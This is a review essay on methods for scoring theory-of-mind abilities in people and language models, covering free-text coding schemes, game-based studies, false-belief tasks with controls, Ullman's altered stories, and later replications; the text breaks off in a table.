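Translating a word list can introduce more errors. A Japanese speaker who is afraid can say *kowai*, but to describe someone else's fear she would normally use a derived form such as *kowagatte iru*, roughly "is showing fear". A list that translated "afraid" only as *kowai* would miss many of the fears that speakers attribute to others. Japanese speakers also often leave out the subject, so a sentence may not name the person it describes. Fukui's Japanese lists may allow for this, but a researcher who translated the English lists word for word would have both problems.

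Even a large difference between languages can be hard to interpret. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) counted moral terms in models' reasoning about whether to launch nuclear weapons. In one scenario, Claude Opus averaged 1.0 moral terms per response in Japanese and 0.2 in English. The most frequent Japanese term, *dōgi* (moral duty), appeared in 37% of Japanese runs, while "moral" appeared in 3% of English runs. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in reasoning. In examples quoted from another scenario, Claude Sonnet chose to launch in English and to abstain in Japanese. But the fivefold gap in Opus's scores also depends on which Japanese and English words the researchers treated as equivalent.

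Dividing by the number of characters doesn't fully correct for length. An agent that writes three sentences about its companions' feelings and then a page about food supplies will have a lower rate than one that writes only the same three sentences. The page about food doesn't affect the interior share of an agent's references, but that share is unreliable when there are few references, as with Llama in Japanese.

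### How psychologists score free text

Psychologists have coded what people say and write about minds for decades, usually making more than one judgement about each response. In Francesca Happé's Strange Stories, published in 1994, a character says something that isn't literally true and the respondent explains why. Suppose Tom's aunt gives him a scarf he finds ugly, and he tells her it is lovely. Happé's original scoring asked whether the explanation was correct and, separately, whether it referred to a mental state or a physical one, such as an event or an outcome. "He didn't want to hurt her" is mental and correct. "Because it was his birthday" is physical. "He thought it was lovely" is mental and wrong, but counting mental-state words would score it the same as the first answer. Many later studies use a single scale from 0 to 2, which loses this distinction.

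The Frith-Happé animations are silent clips without words or faces, in which two triangles move around and respondents describe what happens. In some clips one triangle mocks, persuades or deceives the other, in some it chases or follows the other, and in the rest both drift at random. Fulvia Castelli and colleagues developed a scheme that scores each description from 0 to 5 for intentionality and from 0 to 3 for appropriateness. Intentionality ranges from movement without purpose to a deliberate attempt to affect another's mental state. Appropriateness measures how well the description fits what the clip's makers meant to show. Someone who describes a deception in a random clip will therefore get a high intentionality score and a low appropriateness score. Descriptions that are both interior and instrumental can get the top intentionality score, because a triangle that deceives another is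 using the other's beliefs for its own ends.

The psychologist Elizabeth Meins introduced the term "mind-mindedness" in 1997 for a caregiver's tendency to treat a child as someone with a mind. To measure it, coders watch a recording of a parent playing with a baby and pick out each comment on what the baby thinks, feels or wants. They judge whether the comment fits what the baby is doing. "You want the ball" fits a baby who is reaching for it, while "you're bored" doesn't fit one who is absorbed in it. Researchers usually express the result as a proportion of all the parent's comments, so parents don't score higher just for talking more. In 2001, Meins and colleagues reported that mothers' appropriate comments predicted how securely their children were attached at twelve months.

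This scheme comes closest to providing what ORI lacks, but it requires independent evidence of what the other person is thinking. Coders have video when that person is a baby, and they could use the private monologues in Fukui's simulations. If Aoi writes that Ren is afraid, a coder could check what Ren wrote in private on the same turn. A match would be weaker evidence than it looks, because one model writes every character and may give them all the same feelings. Nobody appears to have published mind-mindedness scores for a language model.

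The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS) is the scheme researchers have most often tried on chatbots. It has 20 short scenarios, each followed by questions about how you and another person would feel. In one example from *Impaired emotional awareness is associated with childhood maltreatment exposure*, you and your best friend compete for a prize and your friend wins. *How Is Emotional Awareness Related to Emotion Regulation Strategies* gives the scoring rules, which the invented answers below illustrate.

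| Score | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bodily sensation, or not knowing | "I'd feel sick." |
| 2 | An urge to act, or a general "good" or "bad" | "I'd feel bad." |
| 3 | A specific emotion | "I'd be disappointed." |
| 4 | A mixture of emotions | "I'd be disappointed but proud of her." |
| 5 | Different mixtures for each person | The same, plus "She'd be delighted and a bit guilty." |

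According to *Levels of Emotional Awareness* (Lane and Smith, 2021), such measures assess how finely people distinguish emotions and whether they separate their own emotions from others', but not whether the attributions are accurate. Richard Lane, who developed the scale with colleagues, regards it as a measure of a cognitive skill that develops with experience. In the version described in *Emotional Awareness in Schizophrenia Is Associated With Gray Matter Volume*, an answer about thoughts scores 0, so "she'd think I was jealous" scores lower than "she'd feel sick".

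Word matching works unusually well on this scale. *Development and validation of a computer program for measuring emotional awareness* describes a program that scored answers from 208 German speakers, and its scores correlated with hand scoring at 0.97. The questions establish whose feelings each answer is about, which removes one of the main sources of error in counting words from a ten-person conversation. The correlation does not quite prove that the program coded each answer correctly, since errors can cancel out over many answers, and a program that always gave one point too many would still correlate perfectly. The program was also the first computerised version of the scale in a language other than English, and it needed its own validation.

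### What language models score

The largest recent comparison, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), avoids the difficulty of coding text by scoring choices. In the study, 2,099 model agents (separate runs of a few models) and 251 people played two games against computer opponents. The paper uses "mentalization" to mean inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices.

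In the inspection game, the participant was an employee who chose to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking pays when nobody inspects, and working pays when somebody does. The employer tracked the employee's past choices and also allowed for how its own inspections would affect what the employee expected. An employee who always shirked would therefore soon face frequent inspections. Some models received an extra instruction to predict the employer's move before choosing. The game lasted 150 rounds, with these average payoffs per round:

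| Player | Standard prompt | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

GPT-5 and the predicting version of GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and the other groups did significantly worse. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, compared with about a third for people.

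Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse, yet both models earned much more than before. The higher earnings are therefore weak evidence that predicting the employer's moves taught the models to anticipate them. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more (r = 0.74, across eight groups). My best guess is that making a prediction each round broke up a monotonous pattern that the employer could exploit.

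Sohail and colleagues also fitted formulas to the sequences of choices to estimate how each player was reasoning. A player using "reinforcement learning" repeats whatever has worked and doesn't represent the opponent. A player using "fictitious play" predicts the opponent's next move from past moves. "Influence play" adds an estimate of how the player's own move will change what the opponent expects. Influence play best fit the choices of people, of GPT-5, and of Gemini and GPT-4.1 when they predicted first.

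The best-fitting of several formulas can still describe a model's play poorly. Reinforcement learning was the best fit for DeepSeek with the standard prompt, but a simulated player following that formula worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. For GPT-5, influence play reproduced the payoff and the share of rounds worked, but not how often the model switched. Sohail and colleagues treat influence play as a sign of second-order belief. Povinelli and Vonk's objection seems to apply to this too, because the formula's only inputs are past moves and payoffs. A player could learn how the employer tends to react to shirking without considering what the employer believes.

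The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with opponents programmed to reason at one of three depths. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly, DeepSeek's fell steeply, and GPT-5's rose. GPT-5 outscored people at every depth. However, the models received a written record of the last ten rounds, while people relied on memory and had three seconds to choose. Players who adapted to the correct depth more often did not score significantly higher. The researchers collected the model data between August and October 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems.

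On the Strange Stories, models have almost no room left to improve. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 answers from GPT-5 to eight of the stories, and all 120 got full marks. In an earlier dataset that the paper reused, GPT-4 got full marks on 119 of 120 answers and people on 295 of 400. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, which might have helped with a scorer who rewards explicitness. GPT-5's were much closer in length to people's, so length is unlikely to explain its perfect score. Familiarity with the stories might explain it, since they have been around for three decades.

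In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), models were close to perfect but failed on a story about a father's remark in a messy kitchen. Their output included sarcasm as a possible explanation, but the final explanation was that he had looked only at the clean part and hadn't yet seen the mess. Happé's original scheme would record both that this explanation attributes a mental state to him, ignorance, and that it is wrong.

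Models do much worse on the animations. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On clips designed to suggest mental states, the models averaged 2.31 for intentionality and 0.94 for appropriateness. Published averages are 4.3 and 1.7 for typical adults, and 2.9 and 0.5 for autistic adults. Zhang and colleagues note that the models' scores are numerically closer to the autistic group's, but stress that this is not a diagnosis.

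The comparison is also rather unfair, because people watched moving triangles while the models were given sixteen frames arranged in a single still image. Reversing the order of the frames for four of the models hardly changed their average scores, which suggests that these models barely used the sequence of events. Mockery and deception are hard to recognise without that sequence. The low scores may therefore reflect difficulty reading motion from stills more than difficulty attributing intentions.

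*Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97 out of 100 on LEAS, against averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* had reported a similar advantage in 2023. A score of 97 means that nearly every answer gave each of two people a different mixture of feelings. A model that habitually lists several emotions per character could score this high while making little use of the scenario, because scorers don't check whether the feelings are plausible. Researchers also had to change the questions because ChatGPT doesn't report emotions of its own. *The plasticity of ChatGPT's mentalizing abilities* replaced "you" with a person who had a particular personality disorder. The "self" half of the scale then measures descriptions of another character, so comparing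 the scores with human norms is questionable.

Clinicians reading longer texts found a weakness that these scores don't measure. Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues (2025), in *The Linguistic Architecture of Reflective Thought*, had GPT-4.1 interview people about short stories and then write a profile of how each conversation dealt with mental states. Five psychiatrists, who didn't know that a model had written the profiles, rated them from 1 to 5. The profiles scored well on distinguishing one person's perspective from another's (3.92). They scored lowest on connecting internal states with external circumstances (3.63), and the psychiatrists agreed most closely on this dimension. The model tended to describe feelings and events side by side without explaining how one led to the other. Such a text would score high on separate counts of interior and contextual references. A better coding scheme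 would also record the link between them, as in "Dana is frightened *because* the manager criticised her".

### Using a model as the coder

Reading whole passages is slow, so researchers increasingly give the coding instructions to a language model. *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026) tested this on 1,419 survey answers about dating across party lines, which the researchers had already coded by hand into 15 categories. The most advanced models agreed with the researchers' codes more often than two master's-level student assistants did, and improved when given 200 coded examples. The answers had a median length of only 11 words, so the results may not hold for a long conversation between ten agents.

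Simple agreement is a poor check on such a coder, because two coders who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose a person (A) and a model (B) each decide whether 100 passages contain an interior reference.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| **A: no** | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| **Total** | 27 | 73 | 100 |

They agree on 85 passages, so observed agreement is 0.85. If they had said "yes" at these rates but at random, they would both say "yes" to 0.28 × 0.27 = 0.076 of the passages and both say "no" to 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.526, which makes 0.60 in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

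κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

This counts as substantial agreement by a common convention, but the coders agreed on only 20 of the 35 passages that at least one of them marked "yes".

Kappa matters most when what is being counted is rare. Suppose that out of 100 passages, coders A and B both say "yes" to 2, only A says "yes" to 8, only B says "yes" to 7, and neither says "yes" to 83. They agree on 85 passages, but kappa is only about 0.13. Interior references made up only 1.4% of Llama's references in English, so a coder could agree with a human on nearly all of the references and still find almost none of the interior ones.

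Nearly perfect scores also inflate agreement between graders. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used two language models to grade Strange Stories answers and reports agreement of 86% to 100%, but most of the answers were correct, so two lenient graders would have agreed about as often. A high kappa wouldn't show that the codes are correct either, because two coders who both count "I'm afraid Derek has left" as mental-state language will agree and both be wrong. Models trained on similar text may well share such mistakes, so their codes need checking against people's. Zhang and colleagues used three models to score the animation descriptions and tested them on 14 reference examples, but did not compare the models' scores with human ratings of the actual descriptions.

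Coders who agree on model-written text may agree less on text written by people. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026), trained raters judged how complex a person's way of making sense of experience was from how they completed unfinished sentences. When a model wrote the completions to fit a described personality, two raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.93, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. On completions from 83 real people, weighted kappa ranged from 0.49 to 0.81 between pairs of raters. Model-written text may be easier to code because it expresses the intended category more clearly. ORI applies to model-written text, so its coders might agree well, but that wouldn't justify using the same scheme to compare models with people.

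### Whether written reasons reveal what drove a decision

Coders can reliably identify mentions of Dana's fear in a model's explanation even if her fear had no influence on the model's answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and testing this requires evidence from outside the explanation.

Zhao and colleagues obtained such evidence for a different kind of judgement. They showed people and GPT models a Strange Story with two correct answers, one written by a person and one by a model. They asked each participant to identify either the human answer or the model's and explain the choice. The researchers measured 12 features of the answers, including length, typos, punctuation and detail, and used regression to estimate which features predicted the choices and in which direction. They then compared these estimates with the reasons participants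 gave.

GPT-5 was far better than people at telling the answers apart, but worse at explaining how it did so. It often named features that did predict its choices but got their direction wrong. For example, it said that greater detail was a sign of a model's writing, although it was more likely to attribute detailed answers to people. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match in direction and weight, its explanations scored about 0.30, significantly lower than people's. They were still better than chance, so Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that they were pure invention.

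These scores compare average explanations with average choices. Each person made only one judgement, so the human result doesn't show that individuals knew their own reasons. Some features, such as length and detail, also tend to occur together, which can make it hard to tell from a regression which one mattered.

GPT-5 also wrote its explanations after choosing. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, could be more faithful because the model can use it to reach the answer. But Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models often don't disclose information that demonstrably influenced their responses. One way to test for this is to add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

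The same method would work for mental states, using the two versions of the team meeting in which Dana either hears the criticism or misses it because her sound fails. If a model's reasoning mentions her fear but its decision is the same in both versions, the mention reveals little about what drove the decision. If the decision changes but the reasoning never mentions what Dana knew or felt, her state of mind may still have affected the decision, and counting interior references would not detect that.

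## False-belief stories and their controls

A false-belief test for a language model usually consists of a short story and an unfinished sentence, such as "John will look for the cat in the". Researchers score the model's next word. One correct word is weak evidence of theory-of-mind reasoning, so the strength of the test depends on which other versions of the story the model must also pass.

### Sixteen prompts for one point

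In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to 11 models, ranging from GPT-1 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The first version of the paper appeared as a preprint in February 2023, and the journal PNAS published a revised version in 2024. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models' training data came from before September 2021, so it is unlikely to include these stories.

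Half of the tasks follow the Sally-Anne pattern. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves it to a box, and John comes home wanting to play with it. The other half are "unexpected contents" tasks, which Perner and colleagues devised for children in 1987. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model then completes two sentences in separate runs. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something, which tests whether the model has kept track of the actual contents. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say she has found a bag of something, which tests what belief the model attributes to her. In 1,000 samples of each, GPT-4 always completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate".

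Kosinski added three true-belief controls to each task, then reversed all four stories by swapping the two locations, or the contents and the label. The table shows the answer each of three simple rules would produce for the question about John.

| Version | What happens | Correct answer | Names the first location | Names the current location | Names where John last saw the cat or heard it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
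| False belief | John is away when Mark moves the cat | Basket | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Present protagonist | John watches the move, then leaves | Box | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Informed protagonist | Mark phones John to tell him about the move | Box | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No transfer | Mark takes the cat out and puts it back | Basket | Right | Right | Right |

A model that names the first location whenever someone has left the room will fail some of the controls, but an average over all 16 prompts would hide this. Suppose the model always gets the cat's real location right, which accounts for eight of the prompts. It would also get four of the eight prompts about John right, for a total of 75%. A model that ignores belief and always names the current location would get 14 of 16, or 88%. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model got all 16 prompts right, so both models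 would score zero.

Linked scoring also makes a model very unlikely to pass by guessing. A model that guesses between two options passes k linked prompts with probability 2^−k, which is 1/2 for a single prompt, 1/256 for the eight belief prompts and 1/65,536 for all 16. But the rule in the last column of the table, a form of situation tracking that also covers what people are told, still passes every prompt.

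Small and old models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75% (90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks). Kosinski compared GPT-4's score to the average for six-year-olds in a review of 178 studies of children. He pointed out that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people, so the comparison probably understates GPT-4's performance. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* also found GPT-4 at or above human level on false beliefs.

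Scores on the two types of task correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, which Kosinski took as a sign that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. But the models ranged from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to at least 175 billion, and any two abilities that improve with size would correlate strongly across such a wide range of sizes.

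### What a drop in the score means

Under linked scoring, a model fails a task whether it makes an occasional slip or follows a bad rule. If errors were random, a model that got each prompt right 98% of the time would solve 0.98^16, or about 72%, of the tasks. At 90% per prompt, it would solve only 19%. The gap between GPT-4 and its predecessors could therefore reflect a fairly small difference in accuracy on each prompt.

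On Kosinski's revised tasks, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 60% when it only had to pass the false-belief story and its reversal, and 20% once the controls counted as well. The drop doesn't by itself show that the model had been using a shortcut, because the controls also raised the number of linked prompts from four to 16. If its errors were random, a model that passed all four prompts 60% of the time would pass all 16 about 13% of the time (0.6^4), which is lower than the actual 20%. To show that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need to know whether its errors are concentrated in particular versions of the story.

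GPT-4 passed the "open container" control, but its wrong answers were an early sign of where it might make errors. In this version of the story, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, so she knows it contains popcorn. GPT-4 answered "popcorn" in 88.5% of samples and "chocolate" in 11.5%. Kosinski scored the models at their most predictable setting, so this counted as a full pass.

### Ullman's small changes

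*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded to the first version of Kosinski's preprint, which had no true-belief controls and reported that the best model performed at the level of nine-year-olds. Ullman altered one story of each type in four ways, so that the character should either know the truth or have no reason to believe the falsehood. He tested GPT-3.5, which Kosinski calls GPT-3-davinci-003. The table gives the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" for the bag story and the cat's first location for the transfer story. The direct prompts ask what the character believes or thinks. The indirect prompt for the bag story says that Sam is delighted with the bag and asks what she loves eating, while the one for the transfer story asks where the character will look.

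| Alteration | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
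| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 also got the indirect prompt wrong in the transparent-bag story, but later traced this to an extra space in the text. "Chocolate" was the more likely answer with the extra space and "popcorn" without it, so the result is poor evidence for or against theory of mind.

Some of the eight errors are stronger evidence against the model than others. When Sam's friend tells her that the bag contains popcorn, the story states outright that Sam believes her. The model only has to keep track of that belief, so this error is good evidence of missing belief reasoning. The question about Mark is similar, because he put the cat in the box himself. The phone call is less clear, and a careful reader might hesitate, because Mark says only that he is *going* to move the cat and the story still says that John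 doesn't know what happened while he was away. When the bag is transparent or the cat sits on top of a box, the model must also work out what the character can see, so it could fail for a reason other than poor belief reasoning.

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned a general method.

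Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show that a model fails every task or what proportion it fails. He also compared the transparent bag to an intelligence-test item that underprivileged children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was. GPT-3-davinci-003, he argued, might likewise have failed because it didn't understand transparency. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Kosinski's reply concerns how often a model succeeds, while Ullman's multiplication example concerns what method it has learned. Answering either question required a larger set of altered stories.

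### The same changes, many times over

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a set of stories by applying Ullman's alterations to each of Kosinski's originals where they fitted, then tested several generations of GPT models on them. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner.

| Transfer stories | davinci-002 | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
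|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| Trusted informant | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Object on the container, not in it | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 answered almost every example correctly when the character was wrong about the object's location, but none correctly when the character could see the object. The categories are small, since the whole transfer set has only 73 examples, but a score of 0% is hard to attribute to chance.

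In all of the altered stories, the correct answer is the object's current location. A model that tends to name that location will do well on them without considering anyone's beliefs, and will do badly on the original story. The older model's scores fit this pattern, so the last three rows don't show that it understood minds better. GPT-4 tends to make the opposite error, attributing false beliefs to a character who doesn't hold them. Shapira and colleagues recommend requiring a model to answer both a hard question and an easy one correctly, which would catch both tendencies.

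GPT-4 passed the false-belief story, which is supposedly harder, but failed altered versions in which the character knows the truth. Poor comprehension alone is therefore unlikely to explain its failures. This complicates a common use of the true-belief control. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the true-belief story as a baseline and attributes a model's failure on it to poor comprehension rather than poor theory of mind, which makes sense if the model finds true beliefs easier.

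Shapira and colleagues suggest several causes. People rarely write down what is obvious, so a model trained on their text may be more likely to predict a surprising ending than one in which a character sees the cat and goes to it. Training a model to be helpful may also teach it to treat every detail as relevant, including any label the story mentions.

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to Kosinski's published study, proposes another cause, that developers have probably trained or engineered recent models to solve these tasks. It suggests treating it as a sign of this when a model attributes a false belief to someone who can see into a transparent container. GPT-4's results would fit, but a model that had only read many Sally-Anne stories on the internet could make the same error, so the error doesn't distinguish deliberate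 training from ordinary exposure.

### From seeing to knowing

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find which step models get wrong with the transparent container. They added one missing inference at a time to 14 stories and ran each version 20 times. In their example, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model must fill in what she loves eating.

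| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| ... "that anyone can see inside of" | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| ... and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| ... and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| ... and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so at 20% GPT-4 was systematically choosing the label. The version that mentions recognizing the label controls for the length of the added text, and the version with "visualizes" tests whether any mention of Anna's mind would have helped as much. Both improved on the original but neither came close to 90%, so length and the mention of a mental state account for only part of the gain.

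Pi and colleagues conclude that the models lack the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it. The table suggests that this is a failure to reason about Anna's mind, though it is often counted as a missed physical detail. Stating that anyone can see inside the container made no difference. GPT-4 improved most when the story stated that Anna recognizes the ice cream, which left the model much less to infer about her. The step from "she looked at it" to "she knows what it is" is a very basic inference about another mind, and Ullman cites evidence that young children already understand when others can and can't see into a container.

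Kosinski's regatta defence therefore fits these models poorly, although he offered it for an older model that Pi and colleagues did not test. GPT-4 used Anna's knowledge correctly once it had that information, so the results also count against the view that it only matches patterns and always names the label. Even the most explicit wording raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only slightly above chance, so that model was probably missing other steps too.

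The GPT-4 in this experiment was the June 2023 release, which solved 90% of Kosinski's contents tasks. A model had to pass all of his controls to solve a task, but that requirement rules out only the shortcuts the controls were designed to test. The controls included an opened bag and a cousin who tells Sam the truth, but no transparent bag. If each task had also required a correct answer about a transparent bag, GPT-4's score on those tasks would probably have fallen to about 20%.

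### Forty-one open models

Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the company has since withdrawn some of the versions used in these studies. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to study how much of human belief reasoning a system could learn from text alone. The models came from five families, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

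They used 12 transfer stories in 16 versions each, for 192 passages. The versions varied whether the character was present for the move, which location the story mentioned first and most recently, and whether the final sentence used a verb like "thinks" or said where the character looks. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the starting location and the end location:

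log odds = log P(start) − log P(end)

A positive value means the model favours the starting location, which is correct when the character did not see the move. Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning their log odds shifted reliably in the right direction between the two conditions.

A model can be sensitive to whether the character saw the move and still answer many stories incorrectly. Suppose its log odds for the starting location are 3 when the character missed the move and 1 when she saw it. The model favours the starting location both times, so it gets every true-belief story wrong. Average accuracy across the 41 models was 56.4%, not far above chance. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

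Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor additional training to follow instructions had a significant effect. However, OLMo 2 13B beat models more than twice its size. In a supplementary test, seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, were all sensitive to the character's knowledge but scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

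A model's score on linked prompts shouldn't be compared with the human average, which comes from single questions. The 613 participants each read one passage, and about one in six answers was wrong. If adults made errors at random at that rate, they would pass all eight linked belief prompts only about 22% of the time. The true figure could well be higher, because real errors would probably cluster in inattentive people.

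Trott and colleagues also found that no model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers. What the character knew still helped predict those answers after the researchers controlled for a model's log odds, and it affected people more strongly than it affected any of the 41 models. The researchers infer that human belief reasoning may depend on something beyond the statistics of language, especially since these models were trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. But the sample leaves out the strongest commercial models, so the study can't rule out that some text-trained system would match people.

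### The pull of "thinks"

Both people and models named the starting location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". "Thinks" is a non-factive verb, so "John thinks the book is in the box" leaves open whether the book is there, whereas "John knows the book is in the box" implies that it is. In the study's regression, people's odds of naming the starting location were about 2.8 times as high with "thinks", which put the human effect at the 49th percentile of the models' effects.

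One possible explanation is that writers often use "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or wrong, since they could otherwise have written "knows". A model could learn this association from text without tracking what each character saw. Trott and colleagues therefore conclude that language statistics are enough, in principle, to explain the effect of the verb on people, but not the effect of the character's knowledge.

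The choice of verb can distort a false-belief test. "Thinks" pushes a model toward the right answer when the character is mistaken and toward the wrong one when she knows the truth, so a test made up only of false-belief stories will overstate the model's ability. GPT-3.5's errors on Ullman's four transfer alterations fit this pattern. In each case, it gave the wrong location a higher probability after "thinks" than after "will look for". When the question was about Mark, the probabilities were 99% after "thinks" and 54% after "will look for", so the word "thinks" may explain part of the model's apparent failure to understand him.

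### Matching answers and matching methods

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to whether "having" theory of mind means giving the answers people give or reaching them by the same kind of computation. They write the human process as a function f, which takes someone's observed actions and returns the mental states behind them, and the model's process as f′. Two functions can give the same outputs on every test item and still work differently. For example, a lookup table and a multiplication algorithm agree on every product in the table.

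The main illustration is the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Touching the forehead rather than the mirror counts as evidence of self-recognition. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for children.

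The same reasoning resolves a dilemma posed by Kosinski, who argued that if models pass, either they have theory of mind or the tests never measured it in people. Ullman had already rejected this in 2023. Researchers have independent reasons to think that a child who passes isn't using a lookup table, such as how little language she has heard, and they lack those reasons for a model. Kosinski could reply that we credit other people with minds because of their behaviour, and he cites Turing to argue that the distinction between having theory of mind and behaving as if one has it means little in practice. That seems right if we only want to know how a model will behave in familiar situations. It is less reassuring in new situations, where methods that agreed on every earlier test can produce different results.

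Hu and colleagues suggest that most of the positive findings concern matching people's answers, while the negative ones concern matching their methods. These categories overlap somewhat, because a model that says Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn has also failed to match people's answers, on a wider range of stories. Altered stories are still behavioural tests, and they reveal a model's method only indirectly, by showing where it fails. Hu and colleagues also warn that alterations can add complexity, turning a test of belief into a test of general reasoning. Psychologists also disagree about how people attribute mental states, so it is uncertain what method a model would have to match. People may use something like a theory of behaviour, simulate the other person's decision, or read some states directly from visible cues.

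### Which failures still hold

By 2023, GPT-4 could handle some of Ullman's alterations. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability to the wrong location after Mark's phone call, whereas GPT-4 got 83.3% of Shapira and colleagues' trusted-informant stories right. GPT-4 also solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, each of which required passing the informed-protagonist control in both directions. It correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions about the person who moved the object. The only failures that clearly persisted were in stories where the character could see the object, because the container was transparent or the object sat on top of it.

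All of these results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they don't establish that the models of 2025 and 2026 fail in the same way. The 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models* still illustrates the problem with Ullman's examples from GPT-3.5. If a recent model passed the original altered stories, the result would be hard to interpret, because the stories have been public since February 2023. Ullman foresaw this and declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories because a model could train on its output. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, "training away", in which developers keep updating a model on newly published test items and its scores rise even though it still solves them the same way.

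A more informative test would use a transparent container whose contents can't be identified by sight. Suppose Sam finds a clear jar of salt labelled "sugar". She can see the contents, but salt looks like sugar, so she should believe the label. A model that works out what Sam can learn by looking will answer "sugar", while one that has only learned that characters know what is in transparent containers will answer "salt".

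## Broader test batteries, conversations and nested beliefs

A model could pass every Sally-Anne story and still miss a hint, take sarcasm literally or lose track of who heard what in a conversation. So researchers have built batteries that combine many tests, and single tests with longer conversations or more deeply nested beliefs. Each has its own shortcuts that a model can use to pass, and tracking the situation is enough to pass more of them than one might expect.

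### Hints, irony and faux pas

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Each model took every test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. The table compares the models' results with people's.

| Test | What the respondent has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
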